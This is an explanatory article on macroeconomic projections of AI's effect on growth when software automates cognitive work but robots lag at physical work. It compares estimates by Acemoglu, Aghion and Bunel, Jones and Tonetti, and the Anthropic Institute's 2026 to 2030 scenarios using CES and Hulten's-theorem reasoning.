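# How fast the economy would grow if AI automated cognitive work but not physical work

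## The question and the growth theory it rests on

Software can now do a large part of the work that people do at a computer, while robots remain far behind people at most manual jobs. If that gap lasts, AI will do cognitive work (work that needs only a computer and a connection) for years or decades while people go on doing physical work (work that needs a body, a machine acting on the world, or a person being present). Economists' and AI researchers' estimates of how fast output would grow during such a period range from a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth above 25 percent a year. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

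Most of these projections use the same piece of growth theory, which describes what happens to total output when one input becomes very plentiful and another stays scarce. The result depends heavily on how well the plentiful input can replace the scarce one.

### Where cognitive work ends

Models separate the two kinds of work because machines have learned them at different speeds. Tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, a pattern economists call Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute it to evolution, which improved walking, dexterity and vision over millions of years but did not select for skill at chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) expresses the gap in computing power, with sensorimotor tasks needing orders of magnitude more than cognitive ones.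 Supply also differs, because a company can copy a program across a data center in minutes but has to build every robot.

It is less obvious where to draw the line between cognitive and physical work. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, separated jobs that could be done at home during the pandemic from those that couldn't. Using surveys covering nearly 1,000 US occupations, they ruled out any occupation in which, for instance, most respondents work outdoors every day or handling objects is very important. The remaining 37 percent of jobs earn 46 percent of all wages. Dingel and Neiman regard the 37 percent as an upper bound. They included 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers because schools were teaching remotely at the time, and excluding teachers would lower the figure by about six points.

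Other boundaries between cognitive and physical work give different shares. The research group Epoch AI classified individual tasks instead of whole jobs and estimated that about 34 percent of US job tasks can be done remotely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone in a management, professional, sales or office occupation as a cognitive worker, which gives 62 percent of employment. Jobs that mix cognitive and physical work explain much of the gap between this figure and Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent. Doctors and nurses, for example, are cognitive workers in the larger count, but under Dingel and Neiman's rules only 5 percent of jobs in their occupational group can be done from home.

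The share also depends on the country. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other economies and found that those with income per head below a third of the US level may have only half as many jobs that people can do from home. A projection of world growth from a model fitted to US data therefore overstates how much of the world economy is cognitive work.

### Tasks, and how well one replaces another

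Growth models of automation build total output from many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Automating a task means that a machine takes it over. Within a task, machines can substitute for workers at some rate of exchange, but one task may not substitute for another. For example, a restaurant with an excellent menu can't serve dinner if nobody cooks.

The restaurant makes a usable example. Let it have two inputs, recipes (R), which are cognitive work, and cooking (C), which is physical. The standard way to combine them is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function:

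Y = [a·R^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the value of the meals and a is the weight on recipes. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) defines it by how buyers respond to prices. If the relative price of an input falls by 1 percent, buyers increase the relative quantity they use by σ percent. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1, in which case the scarce one limits output, and substitutes if σ is above 1.

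The value of σ also determines how spending shifts. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant gets so much cheaper that its share of total spending shrinks. Epoch AI gives the example of farming, which once made up most of the economy in many societies and now accounts for 1 to 2 percent of US GDP. The opposite happened with textiles in industrial Britain, where powered looms and spinning machines made cloth far cheaper to produce and the industry became a larger part of the economy.

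Suppose the restaurant starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally, and an output of 1. Software then multiplies the supply of recipes while the number of cooks stays the same.

| Recipes | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |
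| no limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

Which column is right hardly matters for the first doubling of recipes, but output depends almost entirely on it when recipes increase a thousandfold. In the σ = 0.5 column, the kitchen becomes a bottleneck, so going from 10 times to 100 times as many recipes adds only 9 percent to output. The cooks' share of the restaurant's income rises from half at the start to 91 percent with ten times as many recipes and 99 percent with a hundred times as many. The σ = 2 column would be right only if better recipes reduced the need for cooking, for example by shifting the menu toward dishes that one cook can make by the hundred.

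### The ceiling on output

The limit of 2 in that example follows from a general result. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so R^ρ shrinks toward zero as R grows. The recipe term then drops out of the formula, and Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·C, a finite limit that depends only on the cooks.

To apply this to a real economy it helps to replace the weight a, which nobody observes, with a share of income, which statisticians publish. Write Y₀ for output before the change and s for the share of income that recipes earned then. In a competitive market the cooks' share, 1 − s, equals (1 − a)·(C/Y₀)^ρ. Dividing the new output by the old one gives

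Y(limit)/Y₀ = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this ceiling for the whole economy, with s as the GDP share of the tasks that become infinitely productive. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. For all cognitive work, they take s to be one third, which is half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP. The ceiling is then 1.14 times current output at σ = 0.25, 1.5 times at σ = 0.5 and 3.4 times at σ = 0.75. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, the formula gives 1.19, though they report a gain of 18 percent. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.9 it is 38 times current output, which would hardly constrain growth in the next few decades.

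The value of s depends on how much work counts as cognitive. Suppose that labor receives 60 percent of GDP, as Korinek and colleagues assume, and that cognitive and physical work pay equally well. If 34 percent of labor is cognitive, it accounts for 20 percent of GDP; if 62 percent is, it accounts for 37 percent. Moving from the lower share to the higher one raises the ceiling from 1.26 to 1.6 times current output at σ = 0.5, and from about 2 to about 4 times at σ = 0.75. The definition of cognitive work therefore matters more when σ is higher.

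At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears. The CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = R^a·C^(1 − a), in which the income shares never change. With a cognitive share of one third, every tenfold increase in cognitive input multiplies output by 2.15. Above σ = 1, output depends more and more on cognitive input and eventually grows about as fast as that input does. Taken literally, the formula then implies that an economy could produce goods with no physical work, which is a reason to be cautious about the formula, since it holds σ constant at every mix of inputs. Trammell and Korinek point out, for capital and labor, that σ may be high when one input is abundant and low when the other is. An estimate of σ from today's economy is therefore weak evidence about its value in an economy with a thousand times as much cognitive work per physical worker.

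Most models of automation across tasks put σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1, though the evidence is partly indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labor. They argue that σ must be lower still, because the capital-labor elasticity also includes the shifting of tasks from workers to machines, which σ excludes. They also note that the share of US business income going to information technology fell from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. This is what we would expect if computing complements other inputs. Korinek and colleagues choose σ = 0.5 and acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The capital-labor estimates do not measure how well cognitive work replaces physical work, which is the substitution that matters here.

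### What can raise the ceiling

The formula holds the physical input fixed. In the limit, output is proportional to that input, so 50% more physical work raises the ceiling on output by 50%. Office workers who lose their jobs to software and retrain as electricians would raise the ceiling in this way. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later version of their review, describes the mechanism in a model with many tasks. Each time the range of tasks left to people halves, they can put twice as much labor into each remaining task.

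Once the economy is close to its ceiling, growth falls to the rate at which physical work improves. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines eventually do 95 percent of tasks but never the other 5 percent. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), about 3.6 at σ = 0.3, and growth then settles at the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks. In their calibration, they assume this rate is 0.5 percent a year, well below today's growth.

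Research is cognitive work too, and discoveries can make physical work more productive. Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if machines take over research while production still needs people. If ideas get harder to find at the rate economists have estimated for the US economy as a whole, long-run productivity growth rises from one third to one half of the population growth rate. With the population growing at 1 percent a year, productivity growth would rise only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. They expect faster growth during the transition, as more computing power is used for research. They also allow that automated research might meet diminishing returns more slowly than human research has, in which case growth could accelerate without limit even though production still required labor.

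### From a larger economy to a growth rate

The ceiling determines how large the gain is, but not how long it takes. If output doubles over 10 years, it grows 7.2 percent a year; if the doubling takes 30 years, the rate is 2.3 percent. Economists call a one-time gain like this a level effect. It raises the growth rate while it is happening, and afterwards the economy is larger but grows no faster than before.

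| One-time gain | Extra growth over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.19 times | 3.5% a year | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 times | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 2 times | 14.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 times | 58.5% | 25.9% | 8.0% |

These rates come on top of the growth the economy would have had anyway. If that growth is 2 percent a year, a doubling over 10 years means total growth of 9.3 percent a year. The rates are also averages. Firms usually adopt a technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so growth in the middle years would be higher than the table shows.

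*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains an example of each kind of projection, either of which could be reported as "the effect of AI on GDP". In one scenario, AI raises output by 7 percent over 10 years, which is 0.68 percent a year, and growth returns to its trend of 2.07 percent from 2036. In another, the growth rate rises linearly from 2.07 percent to 18 percent over 20 years.

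A long enough series of level effects adds up to lasting growth. Trammell and Korinek show that output grows exponentially if capital is abundant and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. At σ = 0.5, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year yields growth of 4 percent a year. If AI automates only cognitive work, the series stops once software has taken over the last cognitive task, and resumes only when robots can start on the physical ones. The length of that wait, the robotics lag, therefore affects growth directly.

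Growth counts as modest if it stays within a few percentage points of the 2 percent trend, up to about 5 percent a year. Double-digit growth starts at 10 percent. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Single countries provide some precedent for double-digit growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compare 12 percent with the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. But those economies were adopting technology that richer countries already had, which the world as a whole cannot do.

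Explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30 percent a year or more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which real world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries, since an economy that shrinks by a quarter must grow by a third to regain its old size. Trammell and Korinek use "growth explosion" in a stricter mathematical sense, for a growth rate that rises without bound or output that becomes infinite at a finite date, so steady growth at 30 percent would not qualify. At 30 percent, the world economy doubles every 2.6 years. A one-time gain of 50 percent, the most that automating a third of GDP could produce at σ = 0.5, equals about a year and a half of growth at that pace.

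## Ten-year productivity estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel

Two estimates from 2024 lie near the low end of the range. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in April 2024, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital, by 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much.

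Both estimates measure how much cheaper AI makes part of today's work, based on early studies of people who worked with AI assistants. They don't describe an economy in which AI does all cognitive work.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem. When one kind of work becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly that work's share of GDP times the percentage saving. Suppose recipes make up 20 percent of the cost of a restaurant's meals, and software makes them 10 percent cheaper. The meals then cost 2 percent less. The owner could save only a little more by buying more recipes and hiring fewer cooks, because the restaurant was already using its cheapest mix and small changes to that mix barely affect the total cost.

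The CES function from the previous section shows what the theorem leaves out. If work with income share s becomes more productive by g (measured as a natural logarithm), then

ln(Y/Y₀) ≈ s·g + ½·s·(1 − s)·ρ·g²

Hulten's theorem keeps the first term and drops the second, which is the only one that contains σ (through ρ). An economist who uses the theorem therefore doesn't need to know how well cognitive work replaces physical work.

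Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel split the calculation into four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks where AI pays × saving in labor cost × labor share

A task is exposed if AI could significantly reduce the time it takes. Using AI for a task is profitable if it costs less than the labor it saves. The formula includes the labor share because AI saves workers' time but does not reduce the buildings and equipment they use.

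### Why the results differ tenfold

The inputs below come from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center that compared the two papers in November 2026. The last column shows how Acemoglu's 0.66 percent changes as Aghion and Bunel's inputs replace his, one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the switch |
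| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The exposed share matters most. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated which tasks large language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel preferred 60 percent, from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who worked from the abilities that jobs require. The 20 percent is far below the 34 percent of tasks that Epoch AI estimates people can do remotely. The 60 percent is close to the share of workers whom Korinek and colleagues call cognitive, but many of them spend part of the day on physical work. With 34 percent and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, the formula gives 0.39 percentage points a year.

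To estimate the share of tasks that would be profitable to automate with AI, Acemoglu used a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. It found that US firms would profit from automating only 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could do. Aghion and Bunel object that this figure reflects prices at the time of the study. Svanberg and colleagues had also projected the share under several rates of cost decline. If costs fell about 22 percent a year, as computing costs had been doing, automation would be profitable for about half of the tasks within ten years. Aghion and Bunel add that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI, which has improved faster.

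The labor savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain among professionals doing writing tasks with ChatGPT and a 14 percent gain among customer service agents to get 27 percent. He excluded a study in which programmers gained 56 percent because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included that study and used 25 percent for the service agents, the level those workers reached after a few months with the tool. Together with the 40 percent for writing, these figures average 40 percent.

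The small difference in the labor share appears to reflect a revision. With a labor share of 57 percent, Acemoglu's inputs give a ten-year gain of 0.71 percent, the figure that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted from the April 2024 draft in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Cowen noted that the figure is easy to misread as annual, and thought that 0.71 points a year would be plausible. Aghion and Bunel later estimated almost exactly that annual rate.

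Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, depending on which studies supply the inputs. The MIT Stone Center gets a higher estimate, 2.1 points a year, by using the same formula with the largest inputs from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from two earlier technology booms, without using task data. Annual labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, as factories electrified. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent when firms adopted computers and the internet. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Both booms ended with growth below its earlier rate, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to be temporary too, so it would raise the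 level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

### Physical work stays outside the formula for ten years

Eloundou and colleagues considered only what language models can do. In Acemoglu's calculation, tasks worth 80 percent of GDP, including nearly all physical work, therefore get no help from AI for the whole decade. In Aghion and Bunel's, the share that gets no help is 40 percent. The calculations assume a robotics lag of at least ten years without forecasting it, so they can't account for a breakthrough in robotics in, for example, the sixth year.

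The wait for robots makes little difference to these results, though. If capable robots existed from the start, every task in the economy would be exposed to AI. With the other inputs unchanged, Acemoglu's ten-year gain would then rise from 0.66 to 3.3 percent and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8 to 11.4 percent, or 1.1 points a year. Growth would still be modest, because in these estimates AI saves only 27 to 40 percent of labor costs and is profitable in at most half of the exposed tasks. The wait matters much more in models where software does cognitive work almost for free and physical work becomes the bottleneck.

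### How well the approximation holds

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, so it is approximate for a 40 percent gain. The CES function gives a way to check the error. In Aghion and Bunel's calculation, AI helps workers who earn 17 percent of GDP (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.57).

| Productivity of the affected work | Output gain at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 5.1% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
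| 100 times | 20% | 120% | 545% |

In the first row, the results are slightly below the formula's 6.8 percent, and the choice of σ changes the ten-year gain by little more than one percentage point. The approximation is therefore good enough for AI assistants. In the second row, the results depend heavily on σ, which the theorem leaves out, so a low estimate from this method is not evidence that growth would stay low if AI took over whole categories of cognitive work.

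Economists who replaced the approximation with a fuller model, but used similar inputs, got similar answers. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* models many sectors that buy from one another and estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to 65 US industries and found a gain of up to 0.9 points a year, with the smallest gains in industries where work is mostly manual. They note that uneven progress across industries could reduce the overall gain through a Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward the industries that improve slowly.

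### AI capabilities since 2024

A more serious objection is that the inputs describe the AI of 2023. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the estimate of about 1 percent of GDP over a decade comes from essentially freezing that year's capabilities for ten years. This objection applies only partly to Aghion and Bunel's estimate, because they assume computing gets cheaper. But they also took their labor savings from experiments published in 2023 and kept the exposed share fixed.

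Acemoglu defended the low inputs in Fortune (2024). Doctors, for example, could benefit from AI in diagnosis and in choosing treatments, but only if models became much more reliable. In the April 2024 draft, Acemoglu also argued for a lower estimate because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expected smaller savings on tasks where a good decision depends on context and there is no objective outcome to learn from, which brought the ten-year gain below 0.55 percent.

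Models have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, November 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites evidence that AI can complete ever longer software tasks and that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If prices fall in proportion, the cost of a given capability drops by two thirds a year. The fastest decline Svanberg and colleagues considered, 50 percent a year, would make AI worth using in about 80 percent of exposed tasks after ten years. Using 80 percent in Aghion and Bunel's calculation raises their result from 0.68 to 1.09 percentage points a year.

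The assumption of fixed capabilities has already failed, at least in programming and mathematics. Acemoglu's point about tasks with no clear measure of success is harder to dismiss, because answers in both fields are fairly easy to check. Better models raise productivity only where firms use them, and firms have adopted AI more slowly than it has improved.

### Research and new capital

The formula covers the production of goods and services but not research, which could matter more in the long run because new ideas can raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel therefore describe their estimate as a possible lower bound. They left research out because nobody knows how large the effect is or when it will arrive. Their example of AI-assisted research is GNoME, a system that has suggested millions of possible new materials. Someone still has to make and test each one, which is physical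 work. Aghion and Bunel add that their estimate could also be too high, because a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep new competitors out.

TFP also excludes growth that comes from adding capital. In the standard growth model, higher productivity makes investment more profitable, and capital accumulates until GDP has risen by the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. If that share is 60 percent, Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66 percent implies a GDP gain of 1.1 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent implies 11.4 percent. The GDP gains are about two thirds larger than the TFP gains, but still too small to imply explosive growth.

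It also doesn't capture the investment boom that AI has set off. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve staff paper, reports the paper's projection that investment related to data centers will reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2 percent of US GDP. About half of the money goes to imports, mainly high-tech equipment, so US output rises by much less than the amount spent. Delays in getting physical inputs are already slowing construction. The wait for some gas turbines, which power companies need to supply the data centers, has grown from two years to more than five.

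### What US data show so far

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate US productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the newest models.

Industry data support the same conclusion. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that labor productivity has been well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gain. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall pickup. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in that sector, which includes software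 and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. It has also grown much faster than productivity in the whole economy. Automating only cognitive work would produce this pattern in its early stages, though the timing alone does not show that AI is the cause.

One reason for the small total is that most people still use AI lightly. According to 金融界's account of the staff paper, more than 40 percent of workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent use it every day. The Census Bureau finds that about 20 percent of firms use AI, while other surveys, with different questions and samples, put the share at 58 to 78 percent. Most firms that use AI do so in only a few departments, and relatively few use it in research and development.

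These figures are hard to compare with the forecasts, which count tasks. Acemoglu expected AI to have a meaningful effect on 4.6 percent of tasks within a decade (20 percent times 23 percent). If daily AI users did half their work with it, AI would already be involved in about 5 percent of all work. That would make 4.6 percent look too low as a forecast of use, but use alone does not show that firms save 27 percent of the labor cost. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives and found that measured gains lag behind perceived ones. The gains also seem to come more from innovation and higher demand than from lower costs, in which case a formula based on cost savings misses part of the benefit.

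Estimates made since 2024 still differ. The Canadian bank BMO reports that the Congressional Budget Office assumes about 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, close to Acemoglu's figure. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that AI models available then could add 1.8 points a year to labor productivity growth, and in early 2026 they lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

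AI's small effects on productivity today are consistent with either modest or rapid growth later. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel recount that early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a single rotating shaft. The large gains came only after each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor. Carollo and colleagues likewise think most of the transition to AI is still ahead.

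The two paths are still too close to tell apart in the data. Suppose that on the modest path AI adds 0.07 percentage points to productivity growth every year, as Acemoglu estimated, and that on the steep path it added 0.05 points in 2024 and its contribution doubles each year. In 2026 the steep path is ahead by only 0.13 points, well within the normal year-to-year variation in productivity growth. By 2028 the difference is 0.73 points, nearly as large as the boost from computers and the internet, and by 2030 it is more than 3 points.

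## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2026 to 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a single model of the US economy and ran it with three sets of inputs, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. In the year to January 2030, the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent respectively, compared with 2 percent without AI. Estimates this far apart usually come from different models, which makes it hard to tell which assumptions people disagree about, but these differ only in their inputs.

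The Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Two of its five authors are academic economists. Anton Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia, according to Anthropic, and Charles Jones is on leave from Stanford, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The others are Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Anthropic gains if customers and investors expect a lot from AI, so the paper's inputs deserve a close look. Outside economists commented on a draft, including Acemoglu, whose own estimate is close to the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues do not present the scenarios as predictions or give them probabilities.

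### Which work AI affects

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI can help with or take over tasks only in these occupations. All other workers, including builders, cooks, cleaners and drivers, are exactly as productive as they would be without AI.

Because this boundary follows job titles, it counts all of a nurse's work as cognitive, and in every scenario AI can eventually do all the work of cognitive occupations. Yet the paper's companion website, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, gives bathing a patient as an example of something AI can't do, and it names nursing as a less exposed job that displaced programmers might move into. The inconsistency matters little for 2030, because even in the extreme scenario AI can do only 50 percent of the economy's tasks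 by then, but it would matter more in a longer projection.

Each task in the model consists of many instances. For example, reviewing contracts is a task and each contract is an instance, so AI can review some contracts while lawyers review the rest. The elasticity of substitution σ between any two instances is 0.5.

### The five inputs

A scenario consists mainly of five numbers. *Tasks within reach* (m) is the share of all work, weighted by wages, that AI affects. *Diffusion* (d) is the share of instances of those tasks in which people use AI. The *gain per task* (a) measures, as a natural logarithm, how much cheaper an instance becomes with AI. The *share automated* (ψ) is the fraction of the instances where people use AI that it handles without a worker. *New tasks created* (ρ) is the amount of new work for people that appears for each unit of work AI takes over.

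| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks within reach (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share automated (ψ) | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks created (ρ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |

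A gain of 0.30 makes the work 35 percent more productive, and a gain of 0.80 makes it 2.2 times as productive.

The starting values come from data, though often indirectly. The 14 percent measures how much of each occupation's work people already do with Anthropic's Claude models, counting use as an assistant as half. Korinek and colleagues set diffusion at 10 percent because 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but for few tasks. The starting gains are based on field trials. They are about a quarter of the 1.6 that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude, a figure that would make the work five times as productive. The modest scenario's value of 0.5 for new tasks matches US experience from 1987 to 2017, when new work replaced about half of what machines took over.

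The values for 2030 are assumptions. The values for tasks within AI's reach span the range that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for language models. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI spreads far faster than earlier technologies did. The share of work done with AI has to grow about 2.4-fold every year, compared with 1.35-fold in the modest scenario.

Even so, the extreme scenario is far from automating all cognitive work. In the model, AI is used for 30 percent of all work, or 48 percent of cognitive work, and does nine tenths of that work autonomously. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026), though, describes the scenario as a future in which AI does almost all knowledge work autonomously.

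### From cheaper tasks to GDP

The first step is Hulten's theorem, the same shortcut that Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel used. The gain in TFP is approximately the labor share times m × d × a. In the substantial scenario that is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. The share automated doesn't appear in this formula, because a given saving raises TFP by the same amount whether AI assists a worker or replaces one.

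GDP rises by much more, 8.3 percent. Suppose that reviewing a contract costs a law firm $100 in wages and that AI can do it for $64, as a gain of 0.45 implies. TFP rises by only the $36 saved, because the other $64 pays for computers. But if the computers are new and the reviewer finds other work worth $100, the economy produces $100 more than before. Automation thus raises GDP partly by letting capital do work that used to need people, which requires building more capital.

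In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so this adds a little over 5 percent to GDP. The rest of the GDP gain comes from TFP, which rises 3.1 percent once faster research is included. In the standard growth model from the previous section, capital also grows after a productivity gain, but a 3.1 percent rise in TFP would raise GDP by only about 5 percent. The scenario model's equations would also give a GDP gain of about 5 percent if AI only assisted workers and never replaced them.

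Some of the extra GDP goes to replacing equipment that wears out, so the amount people can consume rises by less than GDP. At the 5 percent annual depreciation that Korinek and colleagues assume, replacement takes up about 2.4 of the 8.3 percentage points in the substantial scenario and about 10 of the 32 points in the extreme one. Computer chips wear out or become obsolete faster than that, so replacing them would take up a larger share.

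### The results, and what 15.4 percent means

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth by 2030. Its TFP gain is about the same as the one Acemoglu estimates, but arrives in roughly half the time. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than the 4.7 percent the US economy reached in 1999, at the peak of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches double digits, about half the rate that counts as explosive.

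The 15.4 percent is the growth rate in the fastest year. GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40 percent over the three and a half years from mid-2026, an average of 10 percent a year. Anthropic notes that an economy growing 15 percent a year doubles every four and a half years, but nothing in the paper implies that the rate would last that long.

Growth is fastest when the share of work done with AI is rising fastest. That share is the product of two S-shaped curves, which all start from the same point in mid-2026:

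| Start of year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4.0% | 12% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, AI takes on another 13 percent of the economy's work during 2029. If the curves continued, AI's share would rise by 12 points in 2030, 9 points in 2031, and less each year after that as it approached the 62.4 percent limit. The high growth rate is therefore mostly a one-time rise in the level of output, compressed into a few years.

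Nobody can yet rule out any of the scenarios, because almost all the divergence in the table comes after 2027. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading. The share of work done with AI would be a better early signal than GDP, since by the start of 2028 that share is more than three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

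Unemployment holds output down in the extreme scenario. Displaced office workers look for jobs in occupations that AI hasn't affected, but a programmer needs time to become an electrician. If every displaced worker had already found a new job, GDP in the model would be about 43 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent. Slow wage cuts also reduce output because they lead to more layoffs. When Korinek and colleagues let cognitive workers' wages fall freely, the GDP gain was 36.6 percent, and when they made those wages very rigid, it was 29.2 percent.

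### How much capital the economy can add

Since so much of the gain depends on new capital, the results are sensitive to how quickly capital can grow. The model represents this with the elasticity of capital supply (ε), the percentage by which the capital stock rises for each 1% rise in the rental price of capital. Korinek and colleagues use ε = 3 and test other values.

| ε | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
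| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 37.2% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 43.3% |

The Institute chose 3, half of a published long-run estimate, because the long run in that work takes decades. It acknowledges that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. It chose the higher value because automated cognitive work mainly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world will finance and builders can finish in a year or two.

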